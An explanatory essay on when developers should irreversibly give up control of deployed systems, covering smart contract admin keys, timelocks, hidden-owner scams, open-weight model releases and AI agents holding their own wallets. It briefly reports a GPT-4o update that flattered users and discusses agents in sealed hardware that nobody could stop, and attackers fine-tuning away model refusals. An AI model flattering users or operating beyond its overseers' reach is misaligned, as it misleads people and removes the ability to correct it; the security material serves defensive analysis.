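# When, if ever, developers should irreversibly give up the ability to intervene in deployed systems

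## What it means to give up the ability to intervene

Software developers can usually intervene in a system after people start using it. They can patch it, block an abusive user, switch off a feature or shut it down. Some developers deliberately and permanently give up that power. This happens on blockchains, where programs hold other people's money and users would rather not trust the programmer. It also happens when an AI company publishes a model for anyone to download, and it may happen when someone launches an AI agent with money that only the agent can spend.

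Two incidents show the difference that the ability to intervene makes. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In June 2026 an attacker took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a system for private payments on the Ethereum blockchain that its developer, Aztec Labs, had retired three years earlier. Aztec Labs announced that it was investigating, but according to its statement, reproduced in Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, it held no admin keys and could not pause or upgrade the system.

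A company that publishes a model's weights is in the same position as Aztec Labs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025. OpenAI could revert the update, but it has no way to revert the release, which by the paper's count was being downloaded over 3 million times a month.

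### Control

The ability to intervene, or control for short, is a developer's practical power to change, pause, restrict or withdraw a system that is in use. A developer who has a legal right to forbid some use, but cannot see or stop it, has no control over that use.

Control of an AI model depends on who has its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Some hosts also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, without handing over the weights.

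A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when someone calls it. Accounts have cryptographic keys instead of logins, and whoever has an account's private key can sign for it. An admin key authorises privileged actions in a contract, such as pausing it or creating new tokens. A thief who copies the key gets the same powers, so many projects replace it with a multisig, which requires a set number of key holders, such as two out of three, to approve a privileged action.

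Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on Ethereum, so developers who want to keep the power to upgrade use a pair of contracts. Users send their calls to a proxy, which holds the money, the records and the address of a second contract that contains the working code. The proxy runs whatever code is at that address. To upgrade the system, the admin writes a new address into the proxy. The old code remains unaltered on the blockchain, but users' calls no longer reach it. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, therefore treats upgradeability and mutability as separate ideas, though the distinction matters little to a user with money in the proxy. For users, a contract is immutable only if nobody can change the code it runs, by this or any similar method.

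### Renunciation

Renunciation is a deliberate act that ends a control and that the developer cannot undo. Developers renounce particular controls, so they can give up the power to upgrade a contract and keep the power to pause it.

Giving up the ability to intervene is a deliberate act, so losing it by accident does not count. A company whose model weights leak or a team that loses its keys has not chosen to give up control, though the technical result can be the same as if it had. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control*, the manual for a library of ready-made contract code, warns of one such accident. If a project lets a contract administer itself and the accounts that propose changes then become unavailable, the contract and everything under it stay locked indefinitely.

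The requirement that the developer cannot undo the act is easier to miss. In OpenZeppelin's library, a contract can have several roles, such as "minter" for an account that may create tokens, and each role has an admin that can grant or revoke it. A developer who publicly gives up the minter role but keeps its admin role can regain it with one transaction, and so has not given up the power to create tokens.

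Here, "irreversible" describes the decision to give up control, and implies little about whether anyone can repair the harm. A developer that keeps control has the chance to stop further harm. OpenAI's rollback, for example, stopped the flattery but could not undo the conversations people had already had with the model.

Developers can also delay this choice, but they cannot undo it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases one-directional because a company can publish a proprietary model at any later date but can never close a published one. The same holds for an admin key, which its owner can destroy next year as easily as today.

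### Promises and delays

Having no control is different from promising not to use it or being able to use it only after a delay, though people often confuse them. *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), a post by the smart contract auditing firm Consensys Diligence, illustrates the difference with a toy example. A contract holds 1 ether, the currency of Ethereum. One investor may add another ether and withdraw both a day later. If the contract is immutable, its author cannot affect the outcome, so an investor who can read the code doesn't need to judge whether the author is honest.

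If the same contract sits behind a proxy that the author controls, users can no longer rely on reading the code, since the author can replace it the same day with a different program, such as one with a single function, "exit", that only the owner can call. A promise not to do this may deserve considerable trust if the author has a reputation to lose, but the author still has the power, and anyone who steals the key or buys the company gains it. Governments can also order its use. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for every customer to ensure that it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). A promise of continuous service would not have prevented this. If the weights had been public, the company would have had no way to cut off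 access to the models.

With delayed control, the author can still change the code, but only after announcing the change and waiting. Consensys Diligence suggests a 48-hour delay for the toy contract, which locks an investor's money for 24 hours. Someone who invests a minute before the announcement can then still leave a full day before the new code takes effect. With a 12-hour delay, that investor's money would still be locked when the code changed. A delay therefore protects users only if they notice the announcement and the delay is long enough for them to leave.

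The post also suggests that the contract could let its author raise the investor's payout but never lower it. This amounts to a partial renunciation, because the author would keep real power over the system but permanently give up the part that could hurt anyone.

### Four ways of giving up control

Admin-key renunciation is the simplest case. In OpenZeppelin's basic design, a contract has an owner, and certain functions run only when the owner calls them. The owner can call a function named renounceOwnership, which leaves the contract with no owner, so nobody can run those functions again. Ordinary users can still do everything they could before, and the code keeps running with whatever mistakes it contains. The developer can write a better contract and try to persuade users to move to it, but cannot move them. Halborn's *Explained*, a security firm's account of the Aztec Connect theft,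 traces the theft to a flaw in how the contract checked batches of transactions. The team had given up its admin keys, so it could neither fix the flaw nor limit the damage. Another retired Aztec product lost about $2 million the same month, and the team again reported that it held no keys, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026). A contract may have other controls besides its owner, and finding them takes work.

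A timelock, which enforces a delay between the announcement of an upgrade and its taking effect, only partly gives up the ability to intervene. In OpenZeppelin's version, some accounts may propose an operation and others may execute it after a minimum delay, which gives users time to examine the change and leave. OpenZeppelin suggests that a few days may be enough for creating new tokens, while an upgrade may need weeks or even months. The developer keeps all its powers but can no longer use them immediately or by surprise. The delay also applies to emergency repairs, and the ethereum.org guide counts slower patching as the main drawback. The account that sets up the timelock starts with administrative rights over it, including the right to appoint new proposers, which leaves a loophole unless the deployer takes the optional step of giving up those rights. After that, even a change to the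 length of the delay must wait out the existing delay.

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer loses all seven of the host's powers over every downloaded copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Three protections remain. The developer can publish a corrected version, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it cannot guarantee anyone will adopt it. Safety training survives in copies whose users leave it alone, though Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning on common datasets can weaken it. The developer can also stop offering the model, which makes it harder to find. Google did this in November 2025,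 when it pulled Gemma from its AI Studio website after the model produced a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn (2025) wrote in her reply to the company that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. Withdrawing a model quickly does not help much either. In 2024 Microsoft researchers deleted a model called WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it because they had missed a required test. By then several people had copied and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

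Renouncing an admin key and publishing model weights are both irreversible, but only the first freezes the system. Once the key is renounced, every user gets the same contract code for as long as the blockchain runs. Publishing weights moves the power to change the model from one party to everyone, so the original developer has to consider versions that do not exist yet. Casper and colleagues observe that this lack of central control also makes open models useful for research and for spreading power more widely.

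The newest and least settled form is launching an AI agent that holds its own keys. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, with tools such as a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. If only the agent has the wallet's private key, its maker cannot freeze the money or take back a payment. Whether the maker can stop the agent itself depends on where it runs. If it runs on the maker's own server, the maker can shut it down, but this leaves the money inaccessible. If the agent relies on a hosted model, that model's provider can cut it off. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, consider arrangements that remove these controls too. They describe a partnership that lets developers run agents on a network of trusted execution environments, which are hardware that seals a program off from the machine's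 owner. They argue that if such an agent launched a fraudulent smart contract, there might be no way to take down either the agent or the contract. A wallet alone does not prevent a maker from stopping an agent, and many agents with wallets are still far from being unstoppable.

### Irreversible for whom

A developer who gives up a control can no longer use it, but other people may still be able to intervene. Marino and Juels note that a party controlling a majority of a blockchain's computers could halt transactions on it, though such a majority is hard to obtain. More often, authorities work through the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and through companies that keep customers' keys for them. Both can refuse or report a transaction, though a determined user can look for an exchange with laxer rules. A court can order a website to remove a model's published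 weights, and the site's operators can remove them on their own initiative, but copies on private disks remain. Users can stop using a smart contract or a model they no longer trust. Outsiders have occasionally rescued money that a developer could no longer access.

In many cases, one of these people could still stop the system, so it is an overstatement to say that nobody can. But they don't answer to the developer, so expecting one of them to step in is a poor basis for a decision. A useful description of what is being given up specifies who loses which power and who still has one.

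### The order of the decision

Until a developer gives up the ability to intervene, it can revisit every earlier step or abandon the plan, so it should do the work before then.

1. List the controls: every key, role, server and account through which anyone can change or stop the system.
2. Weigh the reasons for giving up each one against the reasons for keeping it. The answer may differ from one control to the next.
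3. Calculate, as far as the numbers allow, whether the people who hold the control are a bigger danger to users than the flaws they could repair with it.
4. Test whether the system can do without repair. For a model, this includes testing what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards.
5. Give up control in stages, through longer delays, narrower powers, expiry dates or gradually wider access, and stop if the evidence turns bad.
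6. Act, and let others check that the control is gone.
7. Review what happened. The findings come too late for the control that is gone, but in time for the ones that remain and for the next system.

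## Finding every control and checking that it is gone

The list of controls should start from the deployed system, because developers' documentation tends to be incomplete. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025) compared the contracts that two large financial services document with the contracts they use. Uniswap, an exchange, had left out 18 of its own contracts, and Lido, which pools users' ether to earn rewards for helping to run the network, had left out 25. The number for Uniswap may be higher, since the study followed only the five addresses that each documented contract called most often.

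The same method works for making a list. The search starts with the known addresses, follows the calls they have made, and identifies who deployed each contract it finds. A second search runs in the other direction, from every account the team has used for deployment to everything that account has created.

For each contract, the list should record who can intervene, how, and how fast. The holder of a power may be another contract with its own administrators, such as a multisig or a timelock, so the search has to continue until it reaches people or an address that nobody can use. It also has to cover every blockchain the system runs on. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), which studies the bridges that move tokens between blockchains, points out that if a token's deployments all share one reserve, a failure at any of them can empty that reserve.

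How quickly a control can be used determines how long anyone has to react. According to Ahmadvand and colleagues, whoever holds a bridge's only upgrade key can empty it within seconds. If a change needs most of the signers to agree and then a 48-hour wait, defenders have two days to respond. In four of the seven thefts for which they had timings, the thief drained the bridge within an hour of a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers. A developer should also time its emergency pause in a drill, since some signers may be asleep when it is needed.

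### The controls of a smart contract

For a typical contract, the list has at least eight entries.

| Control | What it allows | Where to look | After the owner renounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Any function that the code reserves for the owner | The contract's owner record | Gone |
| Separate roles | Creating tokens, freezing accounts and so on | The members of each role, and each role's admin | Unchanged |
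| Proxy administrator | Replacing the working code | The proxy's storage and its upgrade function | Often unchanged |
| Timelock's own administrator | Choosing who may propose changes | The timelock's roles | Unchanged |
| Pause power | Stopping some or all functions | The owner, a role or a separate manager contract | Gone only if it belonged to the owner |
| Data feeds | Supplying a false price or message | The addresses the contract trusts, and who runs them | Unchanged |
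| Outside contracts | Changing code that the contract relies on | Records of past calls | Unchanged |
| Website and domain | Sending users to another contract, or nowhere | Hosting and domain accounts | Unchanged |

Roles are easy to overlook because a contract can have both an owner and roles. Some contracts can list the accounts that hold a role. For others, an investigator has to reconstruct the list from the log entries that record each grant and removal. The investigator also needs to include admin roles. By default, one role in OpenZeppelin's library administers every role, including itself. The library also offers a manager contract that stores the permissions for many contracts in one place. Its administrators can close any of those contracts, which blocks every function the manager protects. Someone who reads only the managed contract will see the manager's address but not the permissions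 stored there or the administrators' power to close the contract.

A contract that needs a price, or data from another blockchain, gets it from an outside service. Whoever runs or deceives that service can move money without changing the contract. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO by feeding false data to the single verifier whose approval its bridge required. Ahmadvand and colleagues count 29 incidents in which attackers exploited a bridge's set-up rather than a bug in its code. In 21 of them, the weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand. In the other eight, it was outside the blockchain, where an outsider could hardly have seen it, so the operators themselves have to list the off-chain services they rely on.

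Many contracts also rely on outside contracts. Jin and colleagues found that the median Ethereum transaction involving a contract in 2024 touched four contracts. USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, is one of the contracts that others rely on most, and its maintainers have upgraded it three times. A contract that holds USDC depends on those maintainers even if it has no owner itself.

The website belongs on the list because many users never call a contract directly. In one of the 29 bridge incidents, attackers hijacked the website of a bridge named Celer, and its visitors lost about $200,000. A website can also disappear. *Hyperion* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes Cryptoz Universe, a set of digital collectible cards whose site advertised that there was no off switch. The data for the cards was stored on an ordinary web server, which later shut down. DeFiScan, which rates financial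 services on blockchains, gives its lowest accessibility score to a service whose users could not reach their funds if its only website closed.

### What renounceOwnership does

OpenZeppelin's function is short, and it does three things.

1. It checks that the caller is the current owner, and stops if not.
2. It replaces the owner's address in the contract's records with the zero address, for which nobody has a key.
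3. It writes a log entry, OwnershipTransferred, with the old owner and the zero address as the new one.

Renouncing ownership leaves a contract's balances, code and roles unchanged. It also freezes every setting that only the owner could adjust, so a contract that is paused at that moment may stay paused forever. *Risk of Renouncing Ownership*, a report from CodeHawks, a site that runs contests to find flaws in smart contracts, lists pausing and unpausing among the functions that a practice bridge would lose. The judge dismissed the report as a known issue.

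Renouncing ownership ends upgrades with some types of proxy but not others. In one common design, the proxy has its own administrator, separate from the owner recorded by the working code. After the owner renounces, the administrator can still install new code that appoints a new owner. In another design, the upgrade function is part of the working code and only the owner can usually call it, so renouncing usually does end upgrades. Some systems keep the address of the working code in a separate contract, called a beacon, which many proxies read. Whoever controls the beacon can change the code for all of them at once.

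An owner can also make the simple mistake of calling renounceOwnership directly on the working code instead of through the proxy. The proxy holds the records, so the direct call changes a record that users' calls never read.

A widely used standard, EIP-1967, specifies where a proxy should store the addresses of its administrator and its working code. Checking those locations takes seconds but misses many contracts. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), a study of 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains, found 196 different storage locations for the address of the working code. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) classed about 21% of proxy uses as custom designs that match no recognised standard, and somebody has to read the code to check those.

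### Contracts that only look renounced

A developer can set a contract's owner to the zero address without giving up control. Anyone can look up the owner, and investors often take the zero address as proof that nobody is in control. Baby BNB Tiger, a token that Yang and colleagues examined, has a function named "lock" that saves the owner's address as the previous owner, sets the current owner to zero and stores a date. Contracts of this type usually have another function that restores the previous owner once that date has passed.

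Other developers keep a second way in. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023), a study of fraudulent tokens on Uniswap, describes scammers who secretly add another of their addresses before renouncing ownership, then use it to keep manipulating the token. Some put the malicious code in a separate contract and do not publish its source, so reading the token's own code does not reveal it.

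The remaining control may even belong to a stranger. In July 2025, security researchers discovered that an attacker had taken over tens of contracts by calling the set-up function of new proxies before their owners did. *CPIMP Attack*, by Dedaub, a security firm that helped with the rescue, explains how the attacker stayed hidden. The attacker inserted a second proxy between the real one and the legitimate code, so the contracts kept working, and the second proxy reinstalled itself at the end of every transaction. Etherscan, a popular website for inspecting Ethereum contracts, displayed the legitimate code because the attacker had written a decoy address into a storage location from an older standard. Rekt's *USPD* describes a project that ran normally for 78 days while someone else had its admin powers.

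If a team renounced its own powers in that state, only the attacker would have control. One visible sign of the hidden proxy was that each call went through two forwarding steps instead of one, so replaying a real transaction step by step is a useful check in addition to reading Etherscan.

### How many contracts can still change

No published study seems to have counted how many contracts advertised as immutable or ownerless can still be changed. The closest is by Yang and colleagues, who compared the websites of 835 blockchain applications with the applications' code. Their tool flagged 459 for at least one mismatch. In 223 applications, privileged accounts had an undisclosed ability to withdraw funds, and in 51 somebody had an undisclosed ability to pause the application. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the tool was right about 92% of the time, and in all 34 of the pause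 cases. But a website that doesn't mention a pause function doesn't necessarily claim that the application is unstoppable.

Estimates for Ethereum as a whole depend heavily on what researchers count. *In Code We Trust?* (Fröwis and Böhme, 2017) found that two in five contracts required trust in at least one third party. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classed only 3% of 44 million contracts as upgradeable proxies, a much narrower category.

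A share of contracts also gives little idea of the money at stake, because a few contracts hold much of it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) looked at the 500 contracts with the most ether and estimated that those subject to an admin key hold about 2.5 million ether. This method can overcount because it includes any contract with an OwnershipTransferred entry in its log. Calling renounceOwnership also writes that entry, so the method would include a contract whose owner had given up control.

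A lack of past upgrades is weak evidence that a contract is immutable. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* found that developers had upgraded only about 10% of the upgradeable contracts it studied, and they could presumably still have upgraded many of the rest.

### A wallet that nobody can use

Developers can also lose more control than they meant to give up. In December 2025, CodeHawks ran a beginners' contest on a practice wallet that combined a multisig with a timelock, with no real money at stake. The wallet requires three confirmations for any payment, and its owner starts as the only signer. Only the owner can add or remove signers, or propose a payment.

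CodeHawks' *renounceOwnership() function can brick the wallet*, one of the reports the judge accepted, includes a test of what happens if the owner leaves too early. The owner appoints a second signer and renounces ownership. Attempts to add a third signer, remove the second and propose a payment of 1 ether then all fail. Because the wallet has only two signers and a threshold of three, any money in it is permanently stuck.

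Waiting for a third signer would not have helped much. CodeHawks' *Inherited renounceOwnership() Function Permanently Locks Contract Administration* (2025) tests the same wallet with three signers. The former owner remains a signer, because the signer role is separate from ownership, so the three could still confirm payments the owner had already proposed. But nobody could propose new payments, and any money left over would be stuck, so renouncing ownership of this wallet is safe only when it is empty.

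A shortage of signers alone is less serious. CodeHawks' *If the number of signers is less than REQUIRED_CONFIRMATIONS* (2025) points out that if the owner removes one of three signers, payments stop because the threshold stays at three. CodeHawks' *Owner Self-Revocation Combined with Signer Removal Creates Permanent Fund Lock* (2025), which the judge rejected as too generic, tests a wallet with 10 ether and two signers and calls the money permanently locked. The owner could still appoint a third signer, but nobody can do so once the owner has renounced ownership.

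The judge rated the renunciation flaw as low severity. Both accepted reports recommend disabling renounceOwnership, which takes a few lines of code. When a developer posting as guiguy asked on OpenZeppelin's forum about doing this to prevent an accident, someone suggested separate roles instead, so that a team could give up the power to pause when it no longer needed it but keep the power to create tokens. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) also recommends separate roles, so that a thief who compromises one does not get the powers of the others.

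### The controls of a hosted model

A company that serves a model from its own computers can make a similar list and mark which controls will not apply to copies other people download.

| Control | What the host can do | Over downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Restore an older version or switch the model off | Gone |
| Standing instructions | Change how the model behaves for everyone | Gone; whoever runs the copy writes their own |
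| Filters | Block requests and answers | Gone, unless the user chooses to run a filter |
| Accounts | Suspend users, limit their requests and review their activity | Gone; a copy needs no account |
| Updates | Replace the model for every user | Gone; the developer can only offer a new version |

Some of these controls work faster than others. When OpenAI undid an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, changing the model's standing instructions was quicker than restoring the previous model. The list of controls should also name other companies that serve the model, since each may have its own accounts and filters. For an AI agent with its own wallet, the list should include the server the agent runs on and the provider of its model.

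### Testing before and after

A developer can use a private copy of the blockchain to rehearse giving up control of a contract. Standard testing tools create such a copy and let the tester act as any account without having its key.

1. Attempt every privileged action on the list, each from the account that should be able to perform it. All of them should succeed. If one fails because the tester got a detail wrong, its failure after the renunciation will prove nothing.
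2. Carry out the renunciation on the copy, with the steps in their planned order.
3. Repeat every attempt. Record which ones still succeed, and why the others fail.
4. Move the copy's clock forward past every stored date and try again, which would expose a lock like Baby BNB Tiger's.
5. Check that users can still deposit and withdraw, and that payments already under way can finish. The walkaway test for security councils similarly asks whether a system can run without the people in charge of it.

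The reason a call fails matters because a test that expects failure can pass when the call fails for an unrelated reason. The two-signer test on the CodeHawks wallet would have accepted any error. The test's detailed log is more convincing because it records that all three calls failed for lack of an authorised owner.

An outsider should draw up a separate list of controls from public records, then make the attempts. Any control that appears on only one list needs an explanation. AI can do much of this first pass. Ahmadvand and colleagues built an AI agent that can check any bridge, and it matched their hand-built checker on 94.6% of the answers that the checker could decide, which leaves about one in twenty for a person to settle. The rehearsal cannot cover the website, the domain or the company behind a data feed, so the outsider also has to check who can log in to those accounts.

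To check that it has given up control of a model, the developer can give an outside tester the exact files it plans to publish, on a machine with no connection to the developer's servers. The developer then suspends an account, changes a filter and installs an update on its hosted service. None of these changes should affect the tester's copy. The tester also lists the protections missing from the files, so that the developer can repeat its safety tests without them.

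After the real renunciation of a contract, the outsider repeats the attempts against the live system. Simulated calls are enough, since they show what would happen if a given account called a function, but don't change the system. The developer should publish the results with the date and every action that still succeeds, including any power it kept on purpose. Somebody also has to keep monitoring the contract, and *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* calls for tools that track changes to a proxy's code and administrator. If either changes after a supposedly complete renunciation, the list missed a control.

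## Reasons to give up control and reasons to keep it

The developer should decide separately whether to give up each control on its list. Most of the reasons for giving one up concern the people who hold it, who may break their word, lose a key or give in to a threat. The developer would keep it mostly because the system and its surroundings may turn out differently than expected.

### Promises that nobody can break

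The argument from commitment comes from economics. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise to stay silent, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise, so the kidnapper can't believe it. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something that would ruin him if the kidnapper revealed it. The kidnapper can then believe the promise because he has a way to punish the victim for breaking it, and both are better off.

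Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that well-meaning governments have a similar difficulty. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams to protect them. People expect it to build the dams once the houses are there, so they build the houses. The best policy to announce in advance differs from the best policy to follow later, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

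For a developer, the argument runs as follows.

1. Users would be better off if they could count on the developer never to interfere with their money or their access.
2. Once users have committed themselves, the developer may find good reasons to interfere.
3. Users foresee this, so they don't fully believe a promise not to.
4. A developer who destroys the power to interfere no longer needs users to believe the promise.

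Operators can have respectable reasons for intervening. Lehman's *Beyond Stage 2* gives three examples from rollups, which are blockchains that run transactions separately and settle them on another chain such as Ethereum. In March 2024, Blast's operators blocked three addresses from withdrawing stolen funds. In June 2024, Linea's operators halted the whole chain and blocked the attacker's accounts after a theft from an exchange. In January 2025, Soneium's operators blocked trading in a joke token that may have infringed a trademark. Many users would welcome the first two interventions, but the third affected people who were simply trading.

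People also believe promises that a developer could break, if doing so would violate a contract, lead to a lawsuit or damage its reputation. This weakens the argument's assumption that only unbreakable promises are believed. Users benefit if a developer can never take their money, but not if it can never repair a fault. The argument therefore supports giving up the powers that could hurt users much more strongly than it supports giving up all of them.

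### Theft, threats and concentrated power

Destroying a key removes the risk that someone will steal it, but other measures can also reduce that risk. Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of having a key stolen in a given year. With a single admin key, that is also the chance that a thief takes over the system. With a multisig that requires three of five keys, the chance falls to about 0.1%, provided that the thefts are independent.

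The signers may not be independent. If all five approve transactions through the same software, and an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting it, the overall risk rises above 1%. Five signers who share tools and an employer offer much less protection than five independent ones. A developer can also limit what a key can do. If a stolen key can only pause the system, the thief can lock up users' money but can't take it.

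Unlike theft, a threat works by making the key holder cooperate. A criminal or a government demands that the holder freeze an account or change the code, and refusing may be dangerous. A holder who has given up the power cannot comply, which protects both the users and the holder. This works only if whoever makes the threat knows that the power is gone and accepts that as an answer. A robber may not believe that the power is gone, and a court may blame the developer for giving it up.

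Another problem with the argument is that some outside demands aren't attacks, such as those from courts acting for victims of crime. In June 2026, Anthropic complied with a US government order to cut off foreign users. Whether its ability to comply was a weakness depends on what one thinks of the order. A developer that gives up control for this reason should be able to say whose demands it wants to be unable to meet.

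The argument from concentrated power is that a developer who can change a program used by millions of people has power over them that they never granted, even if the developer never misuses it. But giving up a control helps only if the power disappears or spreads. Destroying a smart contract's admin key ends one power but leaves others, such as that of a company supplying prices to the contract. Publishing a model's weights spreads power, though in 2026 people still disagreed about whether the benefits justified the risks. The developer also chooses which version becomes permanent, so its last decision binds users for longer than any earlier one.

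Users may also refuse to build on a system that its owner can withdraw. A company that designs a product around someone else's system spends money it can't recover elsewhere, and the owner can then change the rules or close the system. Kydland and Prescott used patents to illustrate this kind of problem. Once an invention exists, a government would do best to let everyone copy it, so inventors need some assurance that the government won't.

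User behaviour doesn't fit the strong version of this argument. Rollups hold billions of dollars, although according to Lehman privileged actors can shut down or censor nearly all of them. Control probably deters only some users, perhaps those in high-value finance or those making politically sensitive transactions, where Lehman sees the best case for unstoppable systems.

### Whether a delay, a wider group or a right to leave would do

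Three milder measures answer part of each argument.

| Reason to renounce | Delay | Wider group of key holders | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promises | Gives warning | Helps if members have different interests | Helps if leaving is cheap |
| Stolen keys | Gives time to react | The thief needs several keys | Helps only together with a delay |
| Threats | Makes the act public before it takes effect | Someone has to threaten several people, ideally in several countries | Fails if the order also blocks withdrawals |
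| Concentrated power | Leaves it in the same hands | Spreads it among a few people | The holder risks losing users |
| Reluctance to build | Postpones the loss | Makes sudden changes less likely | Fails if a business can't move |

A right to leave is worth less than it seems, because leaving costs money and takes time. Many rollup developers aim for a 30-day exit window, in which users can withdraw before an unwelcome change takes effect. Using assumptions from Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, Lehman estimates that withdrawing costs $30 per asset. If 3 million users each held ten assets, a complete exit would cost $900 million. On the same assumptions, the withdrawals would fill every Ethereum block for about two weeks.

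An attacker who seized control would pay only a small transaction fee to start the change. They could then demand a payment slightly below the cost of leaving, and users would save money by paying it. Anyone whose asset was worth less than $30 would do better to abandon it.

Some users couldn't leave however much they paid. If a contract releases someone's tokens once a week, that person may have only about 23 of the 30 days to withdraw, and someone whose tokens are released quarterly may have no time at all. Tokens created on the rollup itself are even harder to withdraw, because Ethereum holds no reserve of them to pay out.

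Lehman co-founded Facet, a rollup that he describes as unstoppable, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also bases his $900 million figure on the assumption that everyone withdraws everything while fees are high. He accepts that the drawbacks of unstoppability may outweigh its benefits for some uses. Even so, his examples show that an exit window can fail people with small balances, locked funds or assets that exist nowhere else.

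A wider group can help more if its members also have narrower powers. OP Labs' *The Endgame for Decentralization in the OP Ecosystem is Stage 2*, published when the rollup Optimism was setting up its first security council, describes a council of at least eight people, three quarters of whom must agree before it acts. With eight members, a thief or a government would have to win over six, and any three could block an action, including an urgent repair.

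Under the more advanced arrangement that OP Labs was aiming for, even a unanimous council could override the code only if there was evidence of a bug. One acceptable form of evidence is that two independently written programs produce different results when they should always match. Any other change would have to wait at least 30 days. In normal times this comes close to giving up control, but it still allows some repairs. It fails if both programs contain the same mistake, because they would give the same wrong answer and the council could not correct it quickly.

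In two situations, these measures aren't enough and only permanently giving up control will work. One is a threat from somebody powerful enough to reach every key holder and patient enough to wait out the delay. The other is a system whose users can't realistically leave.

### Reasons to keep control

Any large program may contain a flaw that nobody has yet found or exploited, and usually only someone with control can repair it. A thief robbed Aztec Connect by exploiting such a flaw three years after the developer had retired the system. But repairs can introduce new flaws, and a thief who gets the developer's key can use it to replace good code. Which danger is greater depends on the system and its age.

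Correct code can also stop working properly when something it depends on changes. The supplier of a price feed may close, or the maintainers of a token the contract holds may change the token's code. A contract without an administrator can't switch to another supplier unless its developers built in a way to do so. The developers can publish a new version and invite people to move, which is one of the designs Lehman proposes for unstoppable rollups. This works for users who are paying attention, but others leave their money in the old system, where it can be stolen, as happened in the Aztec thefts.

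A developer who is unsure about either danger can wait, since it can still give up control later.

Criminals may misuse a system in ways its developer didn't plan for, even when the code works as intended. If victims ask for help, a developer who has kept control may be able to block the criminals or freeze the money, but could also use the same power to block anyone else.

Victims may say that the developer owes them this help. A developer who gave up control can reply that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but this excuse is weaker than it would be for someone who never had the power to help, because the developer made the help impossible. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have had to consider how much weaker it is.

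### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a system that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put its contracts on Ethereum in 2019. As Judge Don Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a pool contract and receives a secret key. The user can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is for an observer to match withdrawals to deposits.

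At first the developers could change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools.

Other parts of the system could still be changed. The developers announced a token, TORN, whose owners could vote on optional features if they locked up their tokens, though most never did. They also created a registry of relayers, who pay the transaction fee for a withdrawal so that the payment doesn't reveal who the user is. For most of these withdrawals, the registry collected a fee from the relayer and passed it to TORN owners who had locked up their tokens.

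Tyler Almeida donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale began using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. The Lazarus Group, a hacking group tied to North Korea, used it to launder stolen money. Thieves took $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity and put almost $450 million of it into Tornado Cash, according to a Dutch court's summary of its judgment (de Rechtspraak, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, 2024).

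On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its contracts, which barred people under US jurisdiction from dealing with them. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev the same month. The pools kept running, and Willett points out that the sanctions didn't stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

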